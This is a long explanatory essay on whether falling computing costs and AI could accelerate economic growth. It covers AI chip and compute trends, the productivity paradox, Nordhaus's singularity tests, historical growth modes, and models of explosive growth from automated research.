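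The world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Production has risen since. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, Google's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

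The fastest change is in the price of a given level of AI performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

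Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is down to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Part of the early fall would then come from shrinking profit margins, not technical advance. The measured rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics contest to a thousandfold for some levels of performance.

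### Why these figures do not make one line

As the table shows, Nordhaus's curve up to 2006 measures something different from the growth of training compute or the fall in AI prices. Attaching either one to the curve would therefore not show a single acceleration.

| Quantity | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | up 1.49-fold since 2023 |
| Cost of training a leading model | up 3.5-fold |
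| Compute used to train a leading language model | up 5-fold since 2020 |
| World stock of AI chips, by computing power | up about 3-fold in 2025 |
| Compute needed to train a model to a fixed level | down about 3-fold |
| Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | down 13-fold |

Only the first row resembles what Nordhaus measured, which was the cost of having a machine do standard tasks. Training compute is the amount a company buys, so it can rise fivefold in a year without any improvement in chips if the company spends five times as much. The last row measures the cost of a result, which both cheaper chips and better methods reduce, so multiplying the 13-fold fall by the gains in chips and algorithms counts those gains twice.

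Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI performance has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. The comparison makes sense in logarithmic rates, since 13-fold a year is a logarithmic rate of 256%, and a sixth of that is 43%, about the pace of Nordhaus's series since 1945. But the price of AI performance also falls when programmers find better methods. The cost of solving a particular problem on the computers of 1960 would also have fallen faster than the price of arithmetic if programmers had improved their methods each year.

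Even the computing power of a given set of chips depends on the task. AI agents are systems that work through a task in many steps. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, and both had improved more than arithmetic speed. Nordhaus also had to deal with measurements that depend on the task when he compared adding machines with computers.

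### One acceleration or several?

The largest acceleration by far in the cost of computing came in the 1940s, when the rate of improvement rose from a few per cent a year at most to about 45%. There was probably a second, smaller acceleration in the mid-1980s, which had faded by about 2005. The cost of computing did not improve any faster in the 2010s, but the use of computing for AI grew faster, mostly because spending rose.

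Epoch AI's estimates imply that higher spending accounts for roughly 78% of the growth in training compute for leading models, measured logarithmically. Epoch AI estimates that training compute rises fivefold a year while training costs rise 3.5-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.4 (5 divided by 3.5) is close to the yearly improvement in how much computing a dollar buys. Epoch AI's range for compute growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, which would put the share of spending between 70% and 90%.

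Earlier growth in computing came mostly from falling prices. Nordhaus estimates that American workers had about one unit of computer power per hour worked in the middle of the twentieth century and about a trillion in 2005. That is a logarithmic growth rate of roughly 50% a year, only slightly more than the 47% a year by which computing became cheaper relative to wages. The stock of AI chips, by contrast, tripled in 2025, a logarithmic rate of 110%, while the price of their performance was falling by about 40% a year.

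Falling prices can drive growth for as long as engineers keep improving the chips, but the size of the economy limits how far spending can rise. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The leading developers have partly avoided this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

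After that they could grow no faster than the total. Fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. If investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2034, roughly equal to present world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

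There was little sign of the limit in late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. According to an August analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If training budgets stopped rising, better chips would still increase the compute that a fixed budget buys, but at the current rate of improvement, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

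## Did the computer speed up the economy as a whole?

Nordhaus estimates that the computing power used per hour of American work grew about a trillionfold between the middle of the twentieth century and 2005. Output per person in the richest countries kept growing at about 2% a year, and Davidson finds that its growth had been steady for 150 years. The growth rate therefore stayed about the same after the computer arrived, which is the most serious objection to the idea that the computer began a new economic era.

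The two figures can be reconciled because an input's contribution to economic growth is roughly its growth rate multiplied by its share of total costs. If computers account for 1% of costs and the computing power in use grows by 50% a year, they add half a percentage point to growth. If falling prices then reduce their share of costs to 0.5%, they add only a quarter of a point, even though computing power is growing as quickly as before. An input that becomes very cheap adds less to growth unless people find enough new uses for it.

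### Productivity since 1947

Economists usually look for the effect of a new technology in the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, hours worked by 1%, and the stock of machines and buildings by 3%. If a third of income goes to the owners of capital and the rest to workers, capital explains one point of the growth (a third of 3%) and labour about 0.7 points (two thirds of 1%). The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth, which reflects better technology and organisation, along with any errors in the other figures.

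TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Great Inflection* (2021) gives these averages for the United States:

| Period | TFP growth per year | Computers at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.1% | Mainframes |
| 1974–95 | 0.5% | Microprocessors and personal computers |
| 1995–2007 | 1.5% | The web |
| 2007–17 | 0.5% | Smartphones and cloud computing |

Productivity grew fastest when few companies had a computer, and its growth then fell by three quarters as personal computers spread. In 1987, in the middle of the slump, the economist Robert Solow quipped that the computer age was everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Hampton (2023) notes in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* that this "Solow paradox" remains prominent more than thirty years later. The best evidence that computers did speed up the economy is the productivity surge of 1995–2007. It came just after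 the decade in which the cost of computing fell fastest, but it faded within about ten years.

The newest figures are for labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which also rises when workers get more equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it grew by 1.5% a year in American businesses outside farming from late 2007 to late 2019, and by 2.3% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. The later rate is a clear improvement, but it is only slightly above the 2.2% average since 1947. Productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, according to bureau figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, and by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

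Productivity growth looks faster when measured over shorter periods. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020, though the bureau had estimated 3.6% a month earlier. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculated a rate of 2.7% a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. That period starts when growth had begun to pick up, which favours a high average. The improvement is also uneven. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 2.0% a year since 1987.

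### Why were the gains so small?

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks that computers matter less than earlier inventions did. He argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique because it brought electricity, gas, running water, the telephone, mass production, the car and air travel, while the digital economy raised productivity growth only once, between 1995 and 2004. TRENDS Research & Advisory reports his calculation that output per person in the United States would be twice as high if productivity had grown as fast after 1970 as in the fifty years before. That is a loss of one and a half percentage points of growth a year over about 45 years.

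If Gordon is right, productivity growth should stay low apart from brief surges. Growth from 2007 to 2019 fits this well. Growth since 2019 fits less well, although those seven years are still a shorter period than the surge he regards as temporary. His comparison is also slightly unfair, since it sets one invention, the computer, against seven.

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, gave a more hopeful answer in 1990 by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. According to History News Network's account of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed, so its owners stacked the floors around the engine.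 Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor kept the old building and most of its faults. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building and new habits for everyone who worked there.

Electricity supplied 1% of the power that American companies used in 1890, 5% in 1900, 25% in 1910 and 53% in 1920. It passed the halfway mark about 39 years after the first power station opened. Counting 39 years from ENIAC gives 1985, and counting from the first microprocessor gives 2010. The productivity surge came between those dates, so David's comparison of computers with electricity fits the record loosely, but nobody could have used it to predict when the surge would start or that it would end so soon.

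Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and his colleagues have developed the same idea into the "productivity J-curve". If a company with 100 employees has five of them spend a year redesigning its work around a new computer system, it sells about 5% less that year. Statisticians record a fall in productivity because they count what the company sold but not the new way of working it built. Later the company sells more with the same people and machines, and statisticians record a gain without having recorded the investment that produced it. Measured productivity dips below its true level and then rises above it, tracing a J.

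The J-curve explains why an important technology might at first seem to do nothing, or even do harm. But unimportant technologies also do nothing, so unless the J-curve's supporters say when the upturn should come, they can treat any run of poor figures as the bottom of the J. Brynjolfsson and two co-authors have also written that the delay is longer when a technology makes more restructuring possible. Anyone who accepts this and believes that AI will change far more than the personal computer did should expect a longer wait, unless AI can do much of the restructuring itself.

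Another response to Solow is that the gains are real but missing from the statistics, which is partly true for computing itself. Hampton reports that the price of computing on ordinary processors fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 over two decades, depending on the measure, while the official price index for semiconductors fell only threefold. When statisticians understate a fall in prices, they also understate the growth of real output.

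The error would have to be enormous to explain the whole slump, though. TFP growth fell by 1.6 percentage points after 1973. If hidden gains made up the entire difference, true output in 1995 would have been about 40% higher than recorded. The error would also have to have grown to explain the slowdown, because statisticians had already missed much of the benefit of running water and electric light.

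Free or cheap AI services pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $172 billion a year by early 2026, or about half a per cent of American output. Consumer surplus is what a service is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it, and official output figures exclude it. Counting all of it would have raised growth noticeably for a year or two, but not by nearly enough to amount to an industrial revolution.

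*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. Across the industries, products and firms studied, the number of researchers had risen substantially, while the growth per researcher had fallen sharply. In the paper's best-known case, Moore's law, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

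The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports the same result as a yearly rate, with research productivity in semiconductors falling by about 6.8% a year, or by half roughly every ten years. Keeping up the steady pace of Moore's law therefore took a steep rise in research effort. If the industry had kept its research staff at its early-1970s size, and each researcher's productivity had fallen just as fast, chips would have improved more and more slowly.

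The result depends on measuring progress in percentages rather than in transistors added, which is the right choice here because economic growth is also measured in percentages. Bloom and his co-authors can explain how computing and research spending could both grow rapidly while the economy grew at a constant 2% a year. On their account, growth will slow when the number of researchers stops rising, unless something other than people starts to do research.

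These explanations can all be partly true. David later argued that economists should stop treating the usual accounts of the paradox as rivals, because when a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy, arrives, it is likely to produce all of their effects at once. That seems right for past data, but the explanations lead to different forecasts. Gordon's account implies little gain from the next wave of computing, Brynjolfsson's implies a large gain after a delay, and Bloom's implies a gain that depends on who or what does the research.

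### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In 2021, Nordhaus proposed six signs that we should already see in the data if an economic singularity were approaching. He defined this as a point at which rapid progress in information technology and AI crosses some boundary, after which economic growth rises ever faster.

Most of them depend on how easily computers can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. With an elasticity of 1.25, companies use 1.25% more capital relative to labour, so capital's share of their spending rises. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 0.5% more, and capital's share falls. As computers keep getting cheaper, they can come to account for most spending in the first case. In the second, they become a trivial expense, and the supply of labour limits growth. Economists call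 capital and labour "gross substitutes" when the elasticity is above 1.

*Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the elasticity is 1.25, the amount of labour is constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital accounts for a growing share of the economy. But that share grows slowly. With that elasticity, a tenfold increase in effective capital per worker multiplies the ratio of capital's income to labour's by only about 1.6 (10 to the power 0.2). If capital starts with a third of all income, its share rises to 44%.

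| Sign of an approaching singularity | Reason to expect it | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour are gross substitutes | Cheap machines must replace workers, not only assist them | Failed or unclear |
| Productivity growth rises | The fast-improving input gains weight | Failed: growth was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises | It should end near 100% | Passed, but the rise was very slow |
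| Capital grows faster than output | Machines pile up | Failed: the ratio was falling slowly |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | They are the part that improves fastest | Passed, but the rise was very slow |
| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | Statistics lag behind new products | Failed or unclear |

Nordhaus extended the trends of the two signs that passed and found that they would take around a century to reach the levels that a singularity requires, so he concluded that it was not near. One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* inferred that he would put the chance of a singularity before 2100 at no more than about 10%. But the tests do not produce a probability. Extending a slow trend for a hundred years assumes that nothing will break it, an assumption that people who expect AI to transform the economy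 reject.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* reruns three of Nordhaus's tests, using five indicators, and adds seven new indicators, with monthly updates. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because a singularity could move it either way. Once machines drive growth, each unit of capital may produce more and more, which would lower the ratio. Nordhaus's finding that the economy failed this test is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

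On 1 July 2026 the lab rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in private capital. Real interest rates were among the mild ones. They should rise before a period of explosive growth, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless they earn a high return. The indicators for growth in output, TFP and labour productivity were all neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

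An indicator can earn a strong rating from the lab without accelerating. For each indicator, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate how far chance alone might move it from its 2010 level. A recent value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% as mild. Because the comparison is with a fixed level, an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually be rated strong. The lab chose this method deliberately because it counts persistence as evidence too, and both of the strong indicators have simply continued their earlier rise. Two or three of twelve unrelated indicators would also be expected to exceed the 80% line by chance. Six did, but several of them overlap, so the excess is modest.

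Another of the lab's indicators gives direct evidence on whether machines are starting to reproduce themselves. It follows a dollar spent on electronics down the whole supply chain and measures how much of it pays for capital and how much for labour. If the capital share were 100%, machines would be making machines without human work. In July 2026 the capital share was flat or falling slightly.

Labour's share of income has kept falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Automation would have this effect, but so would companies with enough market power to raise their prices, and we cannot determine from this figure which is responsible.

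### Is AI changing the picture?

Brynjolfsson said in February 2026 that the productivity take-off from AI was finally visible. According to Fortune (2026), he pointed to the bureau's revision of the number of jobs added in 2025, from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had kept growing, so fewer people must have produced the same output. But the revision removed only about 400,000 jobs, or a quarter of a per cent of American employment, which raises output per worker by about the same percentage. Five months later, the lab that Brynjolfsson directs found no break in labour productivity growth.

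In the same month, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven technology giants. "Maybe there is a J-curve effect," he wrote, and maybe not. Fortune reports that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics found that output in the information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. He inferred that AI was contributing a great deal to productivity. This may well be true of those industries, which adopted AI early, but it is again an acceleration in the sector closest to the computer.

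Stanford HAI reports that researchers can measure productivity gains from AI in narrow tasks, but evidence of gains across the whole economy is still early and mixed.

AI's gains in particular tasks could already be raising productivity across the economy by an amount too small to detect in the national statistics. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of employees get 10% more done with AI and nobody else gains anything. Output per hour then rises by 1.5%. Spread over three years, that adds about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, less than the 1.3 points by which the bureau revised a single quarter's annualised growth rate in 2026.

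The profit margins that Slok examined are also ambiguous evidence. If every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to cut prices, and the gain goes to customers. Productivity could therefore be rising even if margins show no effect of AI. The lack of an effect is harder to reconcile with the belief that AI has already given many companies a decisive advantage over their rivals.

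### What a forecaster has to add

So far the computer age has sped up only one sector of the economy. Forecasters who expect it to end in a transformation need a reason to think the next stage will differ from the last eighty years.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, model two futures for AI as lower and upper bounds. In the first, AI resembles earlier information technology, and output per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. Without AI, growth in their model would fall to 1.8% by 2100. In the second, AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% by 2100, still far below the 30% that Davidson calls explosive. An observer in the first future would see growth of about 2% and might conclude that AI had no effect, even though it had prevented a decline. The same could be true of the computer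 since 1973.

Older computers had a limited effect on the economy because they left most work to people. If calculation takes half the time needed to make a product, and computers reduce that half to nothing, output per hour doubles. Making the computers a million times faster after that changes nothing, because the other half still takes just as long. Hampton sees obstacles of this kind in software, energy, networks, and the skills and organisation that companies need to use computing well. The argument for AI is that it could also take over the remaining work, including the physical work and judgement that earlier software could not handle. Testing that argument requires measuring how much of this work AI does without human help, which benchmark scores and chip sales do not measure.

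Theorists can also build models in which automation leads to further automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data, and the data let machines do more of the work. More data and more machines together push output to infinity at a finite date, though neither would be enough alone. The model shows that runaway growth is consistent with economic theory even if each new piece of data is worth less than the one before. It does not show that real companies are on such a path, and the flat supply-chain figures for electronics suggest they were not in mid-2026.

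A forecaster could instead answer Bloom and his co-authors directly. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, the number of effective researchers could grow far faster than the human population, perhaps fast enough to make up for the decline in what each one produces. This would be a break with the earlier computer age, when machines helped researchers but the growth in their numbers still had to come from people. More computing power alone would not be such a break, since computing power has already increased a trillionfold without raising the long-run growth rate.

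## Does the long history of growth point to another, faster phase?

Economic growth of 2% or 3% a year is all anyone alive remembers, but it is very fast by historical standards. Forecasters who look back thousands of years agree that growth has sped up enormously, but they disagree about the pattern. Some see a few growth modes, with a jump in the growth rate from each to the next, while others see one continuous acceleration, in which a larger economy tends to grow faster. If either pattern continued, growth this century would probably go far beyond anything on record.

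### A few modes, each faster than the last

In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message to an online mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the world economy might move to a faster mode of growth within about fifty years. Its doubling time would then fall from 15 years to between one month and four years. He gave his evidence later that year in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised in 2000.

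Hanson took most of his output figures from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated them from population. This method is reasonable for most of history, because people lived close to subsistence and twice as many people produced roughly twice as much. Hanson replaced the earliest figures with newer population estimates, which gave him 54 data points over two million years.

He then added several exponential curves together and found that a sum of four fitted the data well. In such a sum, a fast-growing curve can start too small to notice, then overtake the others and determine how fast the whole economy grows.

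| Growth mode | Doubling time | Date it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

A simple extrapolation uses round doubling times of 250,000 years before farming, 900 years with farming and 15 years with industry, leaving out the puzzling 58-year curve. On these figures, growth became about 280 times as fast with farming and 60 times as fast again with industry. Another 60-fold jump would cut the doubling time from 15 years to three months, and a 280-fold jump would cut it to just under three weeks. Even the smaller jump would make the economy grow 16-fold in a year, far beyond the 30% a year that Davidson calls explosive.

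The result depends heavily on what counts as a mode. If the curve with a 58-year doubling time is one, the past speed-ups were about 267-fold, 15-fold and 4-fold, and the next doubling time could be anything from three weeks to four years. Hanson suspected that this curve served only to make the industrial transition gradual enough to match the data. In the version he preferred, a new mode can make the old one more productive, as industrial machinery did for farming, and the transition is gradual without the extra curve. The doubling times are then 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, and another speed-up similar to the past two would give a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

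That version also makes a testable prediction. Hanson explained the gap between 6.3 years and the actual 15 by supposing that the economy was still in the middle of its transition to industry, with the midpoint in 2020. Growth should therefore have been speeding up. By Roodman's figures, however, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, which is slower than before.

Hanson dated the next jump by assuming that each mode lasts until it has multiplied output by a similar factor. During the farming mode, for example, output doubled seven or eight times. Depending on which past mode the industrial one resembles, the four-curve version gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, and his preferred version gives 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions give dates between 2067 and 2162. Some of these rely on the growth of animal brains, which he treats as an even earlier mode. Three of the dates had already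 passed without a jump when he revised the paper, and he concluded only that the change was likely within the next century.

He also tested what his method would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-curve version forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version forecast 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. The 35-fold forecast is impressive, but industrial growth was already visible in the data by 1900, and forecasting a mode that has not yet started is much harder.

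On Hanson's account, the computer is a candidate for the next growth mode. It has grown fast enough for long enough, but it has not yet sped up the rest of the economy. He argues that many parts of an economy outgrow the rest for a while, and that nearly all of them slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, one of them transforms the economy so thoroughly that everything else speeds up to match it. He tentatively links the industrial mode to science, because the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, long before the economy grew that fast. He noted that computer hardware had been doubling every one or two years for decades, and that other writers expected computers to take over most human work from the mid-2020s.

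### One continuous acceleration

Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues treated the whole record of world population since the birth of Jesus as one acceleration, and their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that such curves arise because a larger population makes more discoveries, and each discovery allows the world to support more people. He used population estimates going back a million years and found, as Ord summarises, that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the number of people.

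Kremer also compared five isolated regions. Davidson reports that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but population may not be the cause. Eurasia, for instance, also had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia did.

Roodman applied the idea to output and added random shocks to allow for events such as the Black Death. He ran thousands of simulated histories from 2019 onward, and output reached infinity by 2047 in half of them, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The median first year of growth above 30% was 2043. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, an absurd certainty that comes from assuming the fitted equation holds forever.

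Growth rates have risen less regularly than the curve suggests. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took some 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the next had been shorter by the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s, when the first electronic computers appeared, but it is still about 3%.

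Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above 90% of them. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the forecasts. This shift from a run of underestimates to a run of overestimates suggests that the true growth path has breaks, as Hanson's reading implies.

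Hanson found that the best hyperbolic curve reached infinity in 2004 and missed his data by 10% on average, compared with 1.8% for his four exponentials. The closer fit supports Hanson less than it seems to, because four exponentials have eight numbers to adjust and would be expected to fit better than a simple hyperbola, which has two or three.

### How much can the early figures show?

Both readings depend on figures that are partly guesswork. Roodman calculated his first data point, for 10,000 BCE, by multiplying 4 million people by an estimated subsistence income of $400 each. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates many of these studies use, acknowledged that they occasionally guessed.

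Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed the case for hyperbolic growth, thinks the data are too poor to show that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution. He tested population figures up to 1700 and could not rule out a constant growth rate, but because the figures are poor, he did not take this as evidence for one. Davidson notes that Garfinkel suggests the acceleration between 1500 and 1900 may have been a single slow rise in the growth rate, which would not imply another.

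Even rough figures can rule out a constant growth rate from 10,000 BCE to 1700. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years, and Roodman's 4 million people would have become more than 50 billion by the year 1. The estimates of ancient populations cannot be that wrong, so growth must have sped up at some point after 10,000 BCE. But growth also speeds up in Hanson's account, where farming determined the growth rate only from about 4700 BCE.

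In *A note on historical economic growth*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky thinks that if Garfinkel is right, the case for another acceleration would be somewhat weaker but would survive, because a history of distinct growth modes still includes at least one enormous jump in growth. That seems right as an answer to people who treat faster growth as impossible, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. Two jumps are too few to show how often jumps happen, and Karnofsky concedes that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

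### The loop from people to ideas to output

A forecaster who explains past growth with a mechanism can check whether that mechanism still operates, instead of relying on the shape of a curve. The mechanism that Kremer, Roodman and Davidson use depends on the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. Only one factory can use a particular machine at a time, but every factory in the world can use its design. An economy with twice as many workers and machines produces about twice as much. If its technology is also twice as good, it produces about four times as much.

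In Roodman's example, people, machines and technology all start at 1 and the economy produces 1 unit of output. Each generation invests enough to increase each of the three by the amount of current output. In the first generation, all three rise from 1 to 2 and output rises to 4. In the next, they rise by 4, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. The table continues his example for one more generation and compares it with an economy whose technology never improves.

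| Generation | Output with fixed technology | Output with growing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 36 |
| Third | 8 | 1,764 |

With fixed technology, output doubles every generation, which is steady exponential growth. With growing technology, it rises fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold, because more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people.

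According to Davidson, the last link broke in about 1880, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output now made people wealthier and better educated, but no longer led to more people. This explains why growth in those countries stopped accelerating and settled at about 2% per person. Models like Roodman's overestimate recent growth because they assume the link still holds.

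Another possible reason the acceleration ended is that new ideas became harder to find. Davidson found that, in several standard models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still risen with output, even with ideas becoming harder to find at the observed rate. In the same models, the fall in birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been easier to find. He is fairly persuaded by this but thinks it reasonable to remain unsure, since the result depends on the models.

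With the loop broken, growth could fall below 2%. Davidson puts about a 75% probability on the view that steady growth has depended on an exponentially growing population, which supplied more and more researchers. The United Nations expects population growth to slow markedly this century, so on this view income growth should slow too.

### Why 2% a year cannot last

A simpler argument also shows that present growth is temporary. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be roughly 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

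Output measures value, so it could in principle keep growing as people found more valuable ways to arrange the same atoms. Karnofsky accepts that we can imagine technology that would allow this, but he considers it unlikely. The exact limit hardly matters to his argument, because if it were a billion times higher, growth at 2% a year would reach it only about a thousand years later.

Karnofsky therefore has good reason to say that we live in an unusual period. Farming is more than 8,200 years old, so growth can't continue at the present rate for as long as people have already farmed. He says this growth could end in three ways: it could fade into stagnation, accelerate sharply and then reach the limits, or stop in a catastrophe.

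The argument does not show which of these will happen, or when. If we knew only that 2% growth must end within the next 82 centuries, with every century equally likely, the chance that it ends in this one would be about 1.2%. Growth could also decline so gradually that nobody would notice a turning point. Karnofsky thinks an explosion is more likely than a slow fade because the long-run chart shows growth accelerating, but this relies on the disputed reading of history, and growth at the frontier has not accelerated for more than a century.

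The same limits would also make an explosion in growth short. Karnofsky calculates that the economy would run out of atoms in about 250 years if it grew 100% a year, and in 20 years if it doubled every month.

### How AI could close the loop again

Davidson argues that AI could cause explosive growth by restoring the link between output and the size of the workforce, which broke in 1880. He imagines a company announcing robots that can do any human job more cheaply than a person. Owners could then use extra output to build more robots, so the workforce would grow with the economy, as it did when more food led to more people. More robots would find more ideas, which would raise output. Since this loop accelerated growth before, he argues, we should expect it to do so again.

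Davidson finds that many ordinary growth models, including ones economists built to explain steady growth, predict explosive growth once machines can substitute well enough for people. A company with more laptops than workers gains nothing from another laptop, but this limit does not apply to an AI system that replaces both the laptop and the worker. For explosive growth to happen, AI would have to speed up automation across a very wide range of work, in research and in the production and use of new technology.

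In 2021 he put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than a third that it would lead to explosive growth. Anyone who accepts the second figure but now considers such AI almost certain this century would get a probability above a third.

Economists who answered a survey about growth up to 2100 were far more cautious. On average, they forecast that income per person would grow 2.1% a year, and all were at least 90% confident that growth would stay below 5%. Davidson points out that the survey showed them only the data for 1900 to 2000 and did not mention AI or ask about extreme outcomes. These are fair reasons to discount the survey, but they aren't evidence that the economists would otherwise have agreed with him.

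Davidson accepts that some objections have force. In 2021 he doubted that explosive growth would come within twenty years, because there was no sign of it in the economic data. Regulation, slow physical experiments or the time it takes to mine and move materials might also hold growth below 30% a year. He thinks it less than 50% likely that such a bottleneck will prevent explosive growth, partly because China's economy averaged nearly 10% a year for four decades and people already run businesses that grow by 30% a year. Neither comparison is close, because China was catching up with technology that existed elsewhere, and a growing business can hire workers and buy supplies from an economy much larger than itself.

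### Automating research first

AI companies may automate their own research long before robots can do every job. Whether this alone could lead to explosive growth depends on a contest between two forces, which Ord sets out in an equation from a standard growth model:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how much each researcher contributes. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers may make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β is above 0 and reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, the increase in A per unit of time is proportional to A^(1 − β). Because this exponent is below 1, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

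Suppose that AI systems do the research and that A is how efficiently they use computing power. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. With made-up values of 0.7 for λ and 0.5 for β, the exponent is 1.2 and A grows hyperbolically. If the two values are swapped, the exponent is 0.8 and A's growth rate gradually falls. Automating research therefore makes explosive growth possible but does not guarantee it.

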